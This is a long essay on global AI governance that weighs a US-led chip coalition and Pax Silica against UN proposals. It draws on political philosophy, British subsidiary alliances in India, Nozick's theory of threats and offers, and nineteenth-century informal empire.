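UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the broadest proposal, for a global framework, on 23 November at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), he wanted it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, independent oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that could not otherwise put the rules into practice. He asked governments to develop it within a year, as reported in *Guterres calls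 for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. He leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to see it through.

Guterres argued that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body in which the whole world is represented. He said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July, had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. That is more than half the UN's membership. But the Dialogue was a two-day meeting with no power to make rules, so those countries could voice their views there but not vote on any rules.

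An interviewer asked Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She said it should, and that the switch had to be "a condition of the sale". The summit's participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, so that every country could have a basic level of computing power.

### Whether kindness is enough

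The all-affected principle in political philosophy holds that the people affected by a decision should have a say in it. It helps explain why outsiders might object even to a coalition that treated them well. EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Guterres expressed a version of this principle, saying that countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it.

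The philosopher Robert Goodin examined the principle in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) and noticed that one can't always tell whom a decision affects until someone has made it. Selling chips to Indonesia would affect Indonesians differently from deciding not to, and if the coalition never considers the question, they may not appear to be affected at all. Those who set the agenda could therefore leave people out by never raising the options that mattered to them. Goodin concluded that the principle should include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which for many decisions means nearly everybody in the world.

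Even a benevolent coalition would fail this standard. If it cured malaria, it would still have to give Kenyans a say in how much risk of catastrophe its companies could take, because a catastrophe could kill Kenyans too.

Without a limit, the principle would give people a say in too many decisions. Where NATO stationed its troops affected Moscow, but few people think NATO owed Moscow a vote. The Federal Reserve's interest rates affect borrowers in Ghana, who don't vote on them either. A reasonable limit might depend on the kind of decision. China has a weak claim to a say in how democracies defend themselves, but a much stronger claim to a say in how much risk of losing control of AI is acceptable, because its people face the same danger as everyone else. Amodei's coalition would decide both questions, and some of its rules, such as those on chips, would affect both.

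The principle also poses a problem for the UN, because Goodin was writing about people and the UN represents governments. When a dictator's ambassador votes, it isn't obvious that the dictator's subjects have had a say.

Philip Pettit's objection concerns power rather than participation. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a person is unfree when someone else can interfere in their choices at will, even if that never happens. His standard example is a slave with a kind master. The slave may live comfortably, but has to keep the master in a good mood and hope he doesn't change his mind. Pettit calls this domination. His article *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010) extends the idea to countries, which other states, corporations and international bodies can dominate.

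Suppose the coalition gave poor countries free medicines and AI tutors, asked for almost nothing in return, and sincerely meant to continue. On Pettit's view, it would still dominate them if it could stop whenever it liked and they had no other supplier. Their ministers would hesitate to criticize it. An enforceable right to the aid would solve this problem, and a second supplier might, but more generosity would not. A country that could also buy good models from China would be harder to dominate, which is an uncomfortable result for anyone who wants the coalition to win the competition outright.

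Mottley's kill switch would give Barbados part of what Pettit recommends, because the government could turn off a foreign model that had become dangerous. But the supplier could still turn off a model that Barbados needed.

The two views agree about a coalition that is merely kind, but they come apart on other arrangements.

| Arrangement | All-affected principle | Pettit's view |
|---|---|---|
| The coalition shares generously and can stop at will | Fails, because outsiders have no say | Fails, because outsiders depend on its goodwill |
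| Outsiders have a right to supplies that an independent court enforces, but no vote on safety rules | Fails, because the safety rules affect them | Passes on supplies, but not on safety |
| A UN body decides by majority, with one vote for each government | Passes only so far as governments speak for their people | Passes only if something also restrains the majority |

Pettit's view gives the coalition's advocates one good reply. He treats freedom from domination as a goal to promote, so a republican can compare how much of it different outcomes would provide. If China's government would dominate other countries more thoroughly than the coalition would, a republican could support the coalition as the lesser evil while insisting on limits to its power, however good its intentions.

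### The coalition's reply

Advocates of the coalition have four practical replies, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Universal bodies are slow. UN talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and in 2023 Guterres asked for a binding treaty by 2026. In November 2026 he was still urging governments to start negotiating one, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported. If powerful AI is only a year or two away, this record is discouraging. But governments can move quickly when they are frightened. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, members of the IAEA, including the Soviet Union and the United States, adopted a convention on early notice of nuclear accidents by the end of September. An agreement to report AI incidents would be more like that convention than like a ban on a weapon.

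The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed more than 350 experts for *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (July 2026). Over 80 percent expected AI governance to have low coherence in 2035, and more than 70 percent thought that a binding treaty or a serious accident would make it more coherent. These results don't favour the coalition over a universal body, because a world split between an American-led bloc and a Chinese-led one would also count as incoherent. Many of the respondents may expect that world.

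The second reply is that autocracies would hold a veto. China and Russia have one in the Security Council, and in any body that works by consensus a single government can block a decision. But founders can choose other rules. The IAEA's board can decide by vote, and in 2006 it reported Iran to the Security Council by 27 votes to 3. Majority voting doesn't solve the problem entirely, because a great power that loses a vote can ignore the result. Democracies also block agreements. Ryan recalls that talks on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, after a decade of work, when the United States, which would lead Amodei's coalition, rejected the draft and walked away.

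The advocates' strongest argument is that compliance is hard to verify. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 and secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years afterwards. The treaty had no inspectors to catch it. AI adds another difficulty, because an inspector who examined a company's model closely enough to judge its safety might also learn how to copy it. Training a frontier model requires large data centres, which are easier to find than a small laboratory, but chips smuggled into China show that even the US government cannot keep track of all the hardware. Ryan answers that governments should start work on verification early because it is difficult. This is sensible advice about research, but it does not justify relying on a treaty before the research has succeeded.

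Guterres accepts that verification is essential. In September, he warned that isolated and unverifiable voluntary pauses would not work (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). His warning is a problem for Amodei as well, because Amodei's plan to slow AI development would start in the democracies.

The fourth reply is that a coalition can be the first step towards wider rules, as Amodei hopes. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, is a good precedent. Twenty-four countries signed it in 1987, and by 2009 every member of the UN had joined. The early members restricted trade in the harmful chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join besides goodwill. But China and India held back until the members changed the terms in 1990, agreeing to create a fund to help poorer countries comply and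 to give those countries half the seats on the committee that runs it. To follow this example, Amodei's coalition would need to let outsiders renegotiate its standards, but in his essay he writes only that they could meet them.

Some governments want to include more countries in making the rules. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reports that Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. The United States, China, India and Brazil belong to that group, though most of the poorest countries don't.

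China has been recruiting members for its own body. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports that Russia, Brazil and ten African countries were among those that signed up in July to found the World AI Cooperation Organisation. China proposed the organization in July 2025, several months before the American initiative Pax Silica began, so Pax Silica did not prompt it. But a country that dislikes the coalition's terms now has another group to join, which may make it harder for the coalition to become universal by waiting for other countries to join.

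How far the coalition could widen also depends on the rule in question. Any country, including China, can adopt standards for testing models, and these standards work better as more countries adopt them, as the ozone treaty did. The purpose of the chip controls, however, is to keep China behind, so they can become universal only if the members stop regarding China as an adversary. Amodei's coalition could therefore be a first step towards common safety rules, but only if its members let China adopt those rules while the chip controls still applied to it.

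## Benefits for joining and costs for staying out: the subsidiary alliances of British India

The founders of a coalition can attract members by offering benefits for joining or by making it worse to stay out. Amodei proposes to do both, as did the East India Company, the trading company that ruled much of India on Britain's behalf, in treaties with Indian rulers known as subsidiary alliances. The rulers who signed mostly kept their thrones and often got protection they badly wanted, but many lost their armies, control of their foreign policy and much of their land. Defenders of the AI coalition argue that states would join because membership was good for them, but the history of these treaties suggests that a state's agreement to join is limited evidence of that.

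### How a subsidiary alliance worked

The Company had hired out troops to Indian rulers since the 1760s. Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, turned the practice into a system. The treaties varied, but a typical one had these terms:

1. The Company stationed a force in the ruler's territory. Most of the soldiers were Indian, but the officers were British and took their orders from the Company.
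2. The ruler paid for the force, either with a yearly subsidy in cash or by ceding land whose taxes would cover the cost.
3. A British official called the Resident lived at the ruler's court and told him what the Company wanted.
4. The ruler stopped dealing with other powers unless the Company agreed, and let it arbitrate his quarrels with his neighbours.
5. He dismissed the French and other European officers in his service, and hired no more without permission.

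Each term made the others harder to escape. A ruler who was paying for the Company's troops could seldom afford to keep a large army of his own. Once he had disbanded it, he lacked the power to refuse when the Company wanted more money, and he had given up the foreign allies and officers who might have helped him. In 1804 Wellesley wrote to the Resident at Hyderabad that the policy was meant to make the allied states too dependent to join any confederacy that could endanger the British.

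Staying out was also dangerous. Tipu Sultan of Mysore sought French help and put off Wellesley's demands for a new settlement. The Company and its allies invaded in 1799, and Tipu died defending his capital.

### Hyderabad, 1798 and 1800

Nizam Ali Khan, the ruler of Hyderabad, had good reasons to want protection. The Marathas, a confederacy to his west, had defeated him at Kharda in 1795 while the East India Company stayed neutral. He then came to rely on a corps of about 14,000 men under French officers.

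Under the treaty of 1 September 1798, the Company increased its force in Hyderabad from two battalions to six, or about 6,000 men, and the Nizam agreed to pay 2,417,100 rupees a year for it. He also agreed to dismiss the French officers in his service and break up their corps. When he hesitated, the Resident pressed him to keep his word, and in October British troops surrounded the corps and disarmed it without a battle. The Nizam could not dismiss the officers of the British force that replaced it.

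The Nizam fought beside the Company against Tipu and received a share of Mysore's land, but he kept it for only about a year. In the treaty of 12 October 1800, the Company promised to defend him against all enemies and enlarged the force to eight battalions of infantry and two regiments of cavalry. To pay for the force, he ceded everything he had gained from Mysore in the wars of 1792 and 1799, and in return the Company gave up the cash subsidy. He also had to supply 6,000 infantry and 9,000 cavalry in wartime, and he could not negotiate with another power without first consulting the Company.

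In the same treaty, the Company declared that it had no concern with the Nizam's children, relations, subjects or servants, over whom he was absolute. Amodei similarly promises that members of his coalition would keep full authority over their own affairs. The Company's promise to Hyderabad did not last. The British backed a minister, Chandu Lal, who dominated the government from 1808 to 1843. British officers also built up a second force, the Hyderabad Contingent, which the Nizam also had to pay for.

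When the Nizam fell behind on his payments for the Contingent, the Company advanced the money and recorded it as a debt, which had reached nearly 5 million rupees by 1853. The governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, made the Nizam's successor hand over the administration of Berar, a rich cotton region, and some smaller districts to pay for the Contingent. The British returned most of the smaller districts in 1860 but kept control of Berar.

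### Awadh, 1801 and 1856

Awadh, the state around Lucknow in northern India, had been the Company's ally since 1765. In January 1798 the Company deposed its young nawab and put his uncle, Saadat Ali Khan, on the throne. The new nawab agreed to pay 7.6 million rupees a year for a British force of at least 10,000 men.

Wellesley soon demanded that Saadat Ali disband most of his own army and pay for more of the Company's troops. The nawab warned that he might not be able to afford them. Wellesley took this as a reason to demand land instead, although Saadat Ali protested that he had kept up his payments. At one point the nawab offered to abdicate, but he changed his mind when Wellesley would not let the nawab's son succeed him.

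By the treaty of 10 November 1801, Saadat Ali ceded about half his territory, which yielded about 13.5 million rupees a year in revenue. The Company ended the subsidy and promised to defend the remaining half at its own expense. Saadat Ali could keep only a few battalions. He promised to set up an administration that would make his subjects prosperous, and to follow the advice of the Company's officers.

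The Company decided how many troops a state needed and therefore how much the ruler owed. He had to raise the money from peasants whose harvests sometimes failed. If he fell behind, the Company wanted security, and the best security was land. Losing land left him with less revenue to meet further demands, as the Nizams found when they had to pay for the Contingent. In Awadh the Company took land before serious arrears had built up.

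Saadat Ali's family eventually lost the other half of the state over his promise of good administration. British officials complained for decades that the nawabs were breaking that promise, and they had some evidence. But British protection had also removed much of the pressure on the nawabs to govern well. Thomas Munro, one of the Company's most experienced officers, explained in 1817 that a bad Indian ruler normally had to fear a palace revolt, a popular rebellion or a foreign conquest, but British troops now protected him from all three.

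In February 1856 Dalhousie's government presented Wajid Ali Shah, the last king of Awadh, with a treaty that would transfer the kingdom's whole administration to the Company in return for a pension. He refused to sign, and the Company annexed Awadh anyway. His family had fought no war against the Company since 1765 and had lent it more than 30 million rupees. This loyalty did not protect Awadh because the Company no longer had anything to fear from offending it.

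### What the rulers gained

The bargains that the Nizam and Saadat Ali signed look reasonable compared with Tipu's fate. The Nizam's dynasty, which the Marathas had beaten at Kharda, outlasted them and ruled Hyderabad until 1948. Its last ruler was among the richest men in the world. Saadat Ali's family kept its throne for another 55 years, no longer paid a subsidy, and spent lavishly on the buildings, music and poetry for which Lucknow became famous.

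Their subjects gained much less. They may have benefited from fewer wars, but their taxes supported troops who helped keep them from removing a bad ruler. A treaty can therefore benefit the ruler who signs it and harm the people he governs, which is especially worrying when nobody elected him.

### What Pax Silica's members have agreed to

Pax Silica is again the closest existing comparison to the Indian treaties. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the founding declaration of December 2025 with its *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit*. Most of the declaration expresses beliefs and hopes. The signatories recognize that AI is changing the world economy, encourage partnerships in everything from mineral refining to frontier models, and support a "shared and trusted ecosystem" of AI developers. The closest they come to a promise is to say they will "endeavor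 to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology.

They also want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and cooperate in enforcing their own policies against undue access to sensitive technologies. They plan to take "complementary actions as appropriate" against non-market practices, such as dumping goods at unfairly low prices. They do not name China. The declaration has no clause on payment, voting, withdrawal or how members must govern themselves, and it does not prohibit dealings with anyone.

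According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by an American technology think tank, seven countries signed Pax Silica at its launch: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August it had 25 signatories. Tao (2026), in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, lists Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama among the countries joining in June. Most members are democracies, but Kazakhstan, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are not.

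Munro's objection applies more to the undemocratic members than to the democratic ones. If American chips and models helped an undemocratic government watch its citizens more closely, its rulers would gain from membership at their citizens' expense. Amodei's rule against repression would forbid this.

The European Union also joined. In June, the European Commission confirmed in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) that it had signed on the EU's behalf. France had been among the strongest sceptics. Tao, writing in the Chinese state-run Global Times, cites a Euronews report that France described the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe".

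Unlike Britain's Parliament, the EU's governments examined the terms before they agreed. Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* describes a written statement in which the Commission set out its understanding of the bargain. It said that the declaration was "not legally binding" and that the EU would keep its regulatory autonomy, export controls and screening of foreign investment. Saadat Ali had no comparable chance to record the limits of his treaty. Some governments feared that the United States might try to divide them, so the Commission promised to maintain European unity and to seek guidance from the member states before further meetings.

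In November, ten of the members, including India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration (Times of Oman, *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration*, 2026). They adopted common definitions of the technologies and infrastructure they want to protect, including ports, energy networks and manufacturing knowledge as well as chips. They also proposed five working groups, and the State Department said they now had "a common baseline and a path to act on it".

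Even this agreement created no treaty obligations or new trade bans, as Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) points out. Each government would still have to decide on any restrictions later. The working groups may matter more than the agreement's text, because officials who meet regularly can gradually turn shared definitions into shared controls.

### What members receive

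Members hope mainly for reliable access to chips, investment and American technology. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, told the Indian news agency IANS that it was "a two-way street". He mentioned $50 million in aid for an AI logistics platform in Panama, a manufacturing curriculum developed with Stanford University, and the planned zone in the Philippines.

Much of the money is still only planned. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the State Department announced in March that it intended to allocate $250 million to a Pax Silica Fund, but the site could not establish how much Congress had provided or how much anyone had spent. The State Department had also proposed up to $50 million for a cargo-checking project that would start in Panama, but the public listing showed total funding of $0, and as of mid-November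 the site could not confirm that anyone had received the award. Bureaucracy Times is a small outlet and warns that its failure to find a record doesn't prove that no award exists.

In India the protected state paid its protector, but under Pax Silica any aid would go the other way. Members may still pay indirectly. Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* mentions that the EU is set to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips under a separate trade agreement. The EU would own those chips, whereas the Nizam never commanded the troops he paid for.

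### The two compared

| Feature | Subsidiary alliance | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity | The ruler dismissed other European officers and gave up independent alliances | Members aim to rely less on suppliers they distrust, but may trade with anyone |
| Control of foreign policy | The ruler could not negotiate freely with other powers | Members coordinate on supply chains and otherwise decide for themselves |
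| Payment | A large yearly subsidy, or land ceded permanently | No fee; the United States has announced aid for some members |
| Interference at home | A Resident at court, British influence over ministers, and in Awadh a duty to follow British advice | No officials with such powers; a separate, non-binding statement on AI policy |
| Cost of leaving | War, deposition or annexation | No legal penalty; possibly lost investment or access to technology |

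The members have more freedom in foreign policy than rulers in subsidiary alliances had. Four of them, Germany, Australia, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, signed September's call for control of frontier AI although the United States did not. A ruler in a subsidiary alliance would have broken his treaty by joining such a diplomatic initiative with other states without the Company's approval.

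Pax Silica most resembles the Indian alliances in its influence on domestic policy. In June the State Department published a separate statement on AI with 35 signatories. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarizes it as committing them to "pro-growth policies over strict regulations". A government that signed might hesitate to pass a strict AI law that Washington disliked. But it could still pass one, and no American official in its capital has the power to choose its ministers.

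By these measures, Pax Silica is far from a subsidiary alliance. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* reports nearly the opposite complaint, that the initiative is non-binding and unfocused, though Bean defends it. Amodei's coalition would require more of its members, because its goals would limit their foreign and domestic policy.

The Indian treaties also show that an alliance's written terms may not show how much independence a member will lose. Under the Hyderabad treaty of 1800, the Nizam kept absolute authority at home, but he later lost that independence because he couldn't keep up the payments or send the troops away. An AI coalition with mild terms could likewise become much harder to leave once its members depended on it.

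### Offers and threats

A state deciding whether to join an alliance has to consider both the terms of membership and what will happen if it refuses. In "Coercion" (1969), the American philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers, both of which have the form "if you do this, I will do that". He argued that a proposal is a threat if it makes the consequences of an act worse than they would have been in the normal and expected course of events, and an offer if it makes them better.

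Applying this idea to a coalition takes three values. Let B, the baseline, be a state's position if there is no coalition. Let I be its position inside the coalition and O its position outside it. If O is below B, the proposal contains a threat, because the state would be worse off for refusing. If I is above B, the proposal also contains an offer. The philosopher Hillel Steiner later called a combination of the two a "throffer".

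A state that cares only about these values will join whenever I is greater than O. This incentive has two parts:

I − O = (I − B) + (B − O)

The first part is the gain from joining, and the second is the penalty for refusing. The numbers below are invented and could represent security, income or anything else the state values.

| Proposal | B | I | O | Incentive to join (I − O) | Change from no coalition (I − B) |
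|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer only | 10 | 12 | 10 | 2 | +2 |
| Offer and threat | 10 | 12 | 7 | 5 | +2 |
| Threat only | 10 | 8 | 7 | 1 | −2 |

The state joins in every row. In the second row, it is better off than if nobody had founded the coalition, although the penalty for staying out accounts for three of the five points it gains by joining rather than staying out. In the last row, joining is rational but leaves the state two points worse off than if nobody had founded the coalition. An observer who knew only that the state had signed could not tell which row it was in.

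Nozick used a related test. A rational person is normally willing to move from the situation before an offer to the situation after it, but not to do the same with a threat. One can therefore ask whether a government would have wanted the coalition to make its proposal. It would have in the first two rows, but in the last it would have preferred that the coalition had never approached it.

Awadh in 1801 belongs in the last row. Saadat Ali's baseline was the treaty of 1798, under which he still had his whole territory. He lost half of it by signing the new treaty, but refusing would have been worse because Wellesley was ready to take the land by force. The Nizam's position in 1798 is harder to judge. He gave up a great deal, but he feared the Marathas and may have thought British protection left him better off than before.

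### Making it less attractive to stay outside

In June 2026 Amodei wrote that democracies should make it "less and less attractive" to be outside their coalition. This could mean that members develop new medicines and share them only with one another. Outsiders would then fall behind members but keep everything they had before, so the proposal would be an offer. It could also mean that members stop selling outsiders chips that they would otherwise have bought. Outsiders would then be worse off than before, and the proposal would contain a threat.

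Amodei also wants to make it "more and more attractive" to be inside the coalition. The other half of his sentence would add little if it meant only that outsiders miss the benefits, so the most natural reading is that the proposal contains a threat. The threat to neutral countries might disappear if the coalition denied chips only to adversaries, as his first goal suggests.

A country that stays out can also end up worse off without anyone meaning to punish it. If its neighbours join and receive AI-guided drones, it is less safe than before. This is a threat in Nozick's sense only if the coalition uses the danger to make the country join, but the country faces the same pressure either way.

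The political scientist Lloyd Gruber described this kind of pressure in *Ruling the World* (2000). States that can go ahead without the others may remove the old status quo as an option, and the others then join an arrangement they would rather had never existed. He argued that Mexico sought a trade agreement with the United States partly because Canada already had one. Mexico could no longer choose a North America in which nobody had a special deal, so its choice was between joining and being left out.

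There are signs of this pressure around Pax Silica. India was not among the first signatories. Bhandari (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, recalls that people in India worried the country had missed an opportunity. India signed in February. Newswav reports that pressure on Brussels grew after several EU governments moved ahead on their own. In both cases, staying out seems to have become less comfortable because others had joined. But this doesn't show whether India or the EU ended up below its baseline, since both might simply have not wanted to miss a good offer.

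In a statement quoted by LatestLY, an Indian news site, the State Department called Pax Silica "a positive-sum partnership" and said it was "not about isolating others". If that is right, I is above B for every member and O is no lower than B for anyone else. The declaration is consistent with this, since it contains no penalty for staying out. How Washington treats a friendly country that declines to join would settle the matter.

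The EU's negotiations show how easily a threat can look like an offer. The Commission believed that the United States had already guaranteed Europe's access to advanced chips in a joint statement of August 2025, and it wanted Washington to confirm this. If the Commission was right, that access belongs in Europe's baseline. An American official who presented the same chips as a benefit of joining Pax Silica would be counting in I what was already part of B, and withholding them from a Europe that stayed out would be a penalty. A government considering such a proposal should list what it already has a right to before it counts the benefits.

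What a country has a right to is sometimes a moral question. Nozick imagined a man in a boat who finds a drowning swimmer, with no other rescuer near, and will take him ashore only for $10,000. This is an offer compared with the boat never having come, but a threat to let him drown if the boatman has a duty to rescue him anyway. Suppose the coalition had a cheap cure for malaria and gave it only to countries that supported its strategy. Outsiders would be no worse off than if nobody had found the cure, so O equals B on the first comparison. Anyone who thinks the coalition has a duty to share the cure would set the baseline higher and see a threat.

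### The defenders' baseline

Defenders of the coalition can object that B is the wrong baseline, because without the coalition an autocracy might take the lead in AI and dominate everyone else. Suppose a small country's position in that world would be 4. Compared with that, the country is better off with a coalition even in the last row of the table, at 8 if it joins and 7 if it doesn't. The offer that looked like a threat would then count as help, though on disappointing terms.

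The reply is sound as far as it goes. Nozick's comparison is with what would actually have happened, and nobody is entitled to assume that the present will continue. But the defenders' baseline depends on a forecast. Let p be the probability that an autocracy would lead if there were no coalition, and suppose that the country's position would otherwise stay at 10. Its expected baseline is then

B = 4p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 6p

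A country that joins (I = 8) is better off than this baseline only if p is greater than one third, and a country that stays out (O = 7) only if p is greater than one half. These thresholds assume that the coalition is certain to prevent the autocracy from leading. If it might fail, or might itself provoke a more dangerous race, p would have to be higher. A government in Jakarta might reasonably put p lower than a government in Washington would, and might also doubt that life under an autocratic leader would be as bad as a value of 4 implies.

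Even if the defenders are right about the danger, it justifies only the measures needed to prevent it. The coalition should therefore be compared with the least harmful coalition that would work, as well as with no coalition at all. Perhaps the coalition could keep its lead by denying chips to China while still selling them to Indonesia. Indonesia would then have both the protection and its usual supplies, and would be at about 10 without joining. If the coalition cut Indonesia to 7 anyway, the threat from the autocracy would not justify the three-point loss.

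Defenders can reply that selling freely to every outsider could weaken the lead on which the plan depends, because chips can be smuggled or rented remotely. This is a good reason to check where chips go and who uses them, but a weaker reason to require support for the coalition's wider strategy, because a country can keep Chinese companies out of its data centres without joining. The coalition could sell chips to any country that accepted inspections, whether or not it became a member. Outsiders would then face only the restrictions that security required, and a government's decision to join would be better evidence that it wanted to.

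## Dependence without rule: the imperialism of free trade and the AI supply chain

The Nizam of Hyderabad gave up control of his foreign policy in a written treaty. Argentina signed no such treaty, yet by 1900 British companies owned most of its railways and British investors held much of its public debt. Historians have argued since the 1950s over whether Britain controlled such countries. This debate is relevant to AI because most countries will depend on American or Chinese chips, data centres and models whether or not they join a coalition.

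### Informal control if possible

*The Imperialism of Free Trade* (1953), by the Cambridge historians Gallagher and Robinson, began the modern debate. They complained that their colleagues studied only the colonies coloured red on the map, which was like judging an iceberg by the part above the water. Most British money and goods went elsewhere. Between 1815 and 1880 Britons accumulated about £1,187 million in credit abroad, of which no more than a sixth was in the formal empire. The empire never bought much more than a third of British exports in any year.

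Gallagher and Robinson found that Britain followed the same policy throughout the nineteenth century, "trade with informal control if possible; trade with rule when necessary". Historians had supposed that Britain lost interest in empire in the middle of the century, when it believed in free trade, and recovered that interest after about 1880. But Britain occupied or annexed New Zealand, Natal, the Punjab, Sind and Hong Kong, among other places, between 1841 and 1851, and its ministers in the 1880s repeatedly tried to avoid annexing tropical Africa.

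Informal control often began with a treaty of free trade and friendship, which a weaker state might sign willingly or under pressure. In 1810, for example, the British envoy in Rio de Janeiro obtained a treaty that set lower duties in Brazil on British goods than on Portuguese ones. The Portuguese royal family could hardly refuse, since the British navy had carried it to safety from Napoleon. Merchants, lenders and railway builders followed such treaties. After some years, the local people who lived off the trade had their own reasons to defend it politically, so British ministers seldom needed to make threats.

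Loans could also turn informal control into formal rule. By the 1870s, foreign loans had wrecked Egypt's finances, and Britain and France took joint charge of them to protect the bondholders. This provoked anger against Europeans and then, in 1881, a revolt led by an army officer, Ahmed Urabi. Britain invaded the next year, intending to restore a friendly government and leave. But the invasion left the Egyptian government so weak that only British force could keep it in power, so the British stayed. Gladstone, the prime minister, said gloomily, "We have done our Egyptian business and we are an Egyptian government."

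Gallagher and Robinson argued that Britain used its power when a country failed to provide satisfactory conditions for trade or strategy and was too weak to resist, so they did not treat all trade as imperialism. The United States borrowed heavily from British investors and sold cotton to Britain. Its dependence was similar to Egypt's, but it was strong enough to put tariffs on British goods and build its own industry.

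### Argentina

Argentina is the hardest case for their theory, because British trade there was enormous and British force mostly failed. In 1824, after Britain decided to recognize the new states of Spanish America, its foreign secretary, George Canning, wrote that Spanish America was free and, "if we do not mismanage our affairs sadly she is English". That year Barings, a London bank, arranged a £1 million loan for the province of Buenos Aires, which received less than £600,000 after discounts and fees. A commercial treaty followed in 1825.

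The plan went wrong almost immediately. British trade enriched the coast while the interior fell behind, which helped wreck the constitution and start a civil war. Buenos Aires stopped paying its creditors within four years and didn't settle with them until 1857. Juan Manuel de Rosas, who dominated the country from 1829 to 1852, raised tariffs in 1835 to protect local producers, and the treaty did not prevent him.

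In 1845 Britain and France blockaded Buenos Aires and forced their way up the Paraná river. British merchants in the city complained that the blockade was ruining them, and Britain withdrew from it in 1847. Two years later Britain accepted that the Paraná was an inland waterway subject to Argentine law. An Argentine general overthrew Rosas with Brazilian help in 1852. Gallagher and Robinson concede that the attraction of British trade did more to remove him than the British government had.

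The relationship that "The Imperialism of Free Trade" describes came later. British companies built railways under generous concessions, and landowners who exported beef and wheat ran the government. In the 1880s Argentina doubled its exports and increased its foreign debt sevenfold. The landowners wanted the same things as the British government, so Britain did not need to use force. When Argentina defaulted in the early 1890s, bankers pressed the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, to take charge of its finances, but he publicly refused. Argentina negotiated lower interest payments with its creditors, which lasted for several years.

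### Platt's objection

The historian D. C. M. Platt replied to Gallagher and Robinson in 1968, and again in later articles. He argued that mid-Victorian officials saw their job narrowly. They wanted British merchants to be treated the same as other foreigners, and they generally refused to help particular investors or collect private debts. Platt said Gallagher and Robinson had attributed to these officials a more ambitious view of government's role in trade that only developed later. He also thought that Spanish America had too little foreign trade and finance in its first fifty years of independence for outsiders to control it through them. In his view, any high interest that London lenders charged its governments was normal for borrowers with poor credit.

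The quarrel was partly over the word "empire", and *Informal Empire* points out that the central issue was whether historians were willing to accept a new concept of it. But Platt's objection remains strong even if one accepts the new concept. An Argentine minister who kept tariffs low because his friends exported beef was making an Argentine decision. A large British share of a country's trade does not by itself show control. To show control, a historian needs a decision that would have gone the other way if Britain had lacked the power to hurt the country.

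The objection works less well for the Ottoman Empire. In the Anglo-Ottoman treaty of 1838, the Sultan's government abolished its trading monopolies, let British merchants buy goods anywhere in its territory, and fixed its customs duties at 5 percent on imports and 12 percent on exports, which it could not raise without British consent. The Sultan had his own reason to agree, since the treaty would cut off the monopoly revenues of his rebellious governor in Egypt. Even if Britain asked only for fair access, as Platt would expect, that access required another state to give up control of its own taxes. After the Ottoman government defaulted on its foreign loans, a council representing the bondholders began collecting several of its taxes directly in 1881.

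A. G. Hopkins, another historian of empire, later defended part of the argument about Argentina by suggesting that Britain had power over the rules, even where it didn't dictate particular decisions. A government that needed London's money had to manage its currency and budget in ways that London approved of, whoever was in office. This is a real constraint, but most borrowers face some version of it. Doyle defines empire as the stronger state's control of both the domestic and the foreign policy of the weaker one. By that definition, Egypt was part of an empire after 1882, but Argentina was not.

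### Who can cut off whom

AI reaches a foreign user through several layers, and the power to interrupt it differs at each.

| Layer | Who can cut off whom | How fast | What could replace the supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The US government can stop sales of the most advanced chips almost anywhere | New deliveries stop at once, but installed chips run for years | Chinese chips, which are scarcer and weaker |
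| Cloud computing | A provider, or the government that regulates it, can suspend a customer | Minutes to days | A local or Chinese provider, after months of work |
| Hosted models | The developer or its government can switch off access | The same day | Another company's model, or an open-weight one |
| Updates | The developer can withhold new versions | Nothing stops, but the user falls further behind each month | A rival's next version |

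American law covers chips made in Taiwan because the factories there use American designs, software and equipment. The law doesn't disable chips that a customer already has, so a country cut off from new ones would keep its data centres but couldn't expand them. That is serious because the best models need more computing power every year.

Cloud services are easier to interrupt because the customer doesn't own the machines they run on. In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner nearly half owned by the Russian company Rosneft. Microsoft then enforced the sanctions by restricting Nayara's access to its email and other services. Neither India nor the United States had imposed those sanctions, and the Indian government had no part in Microsoft's decision. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

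Synergy Research Group estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 70 percent of the European cloud market, and European providers about 15 percent. Replacing a cloud provider is slow. A company can copy its files to another provider fairly quickly, but it may have to rewrite software that relies on the first provider's tools.

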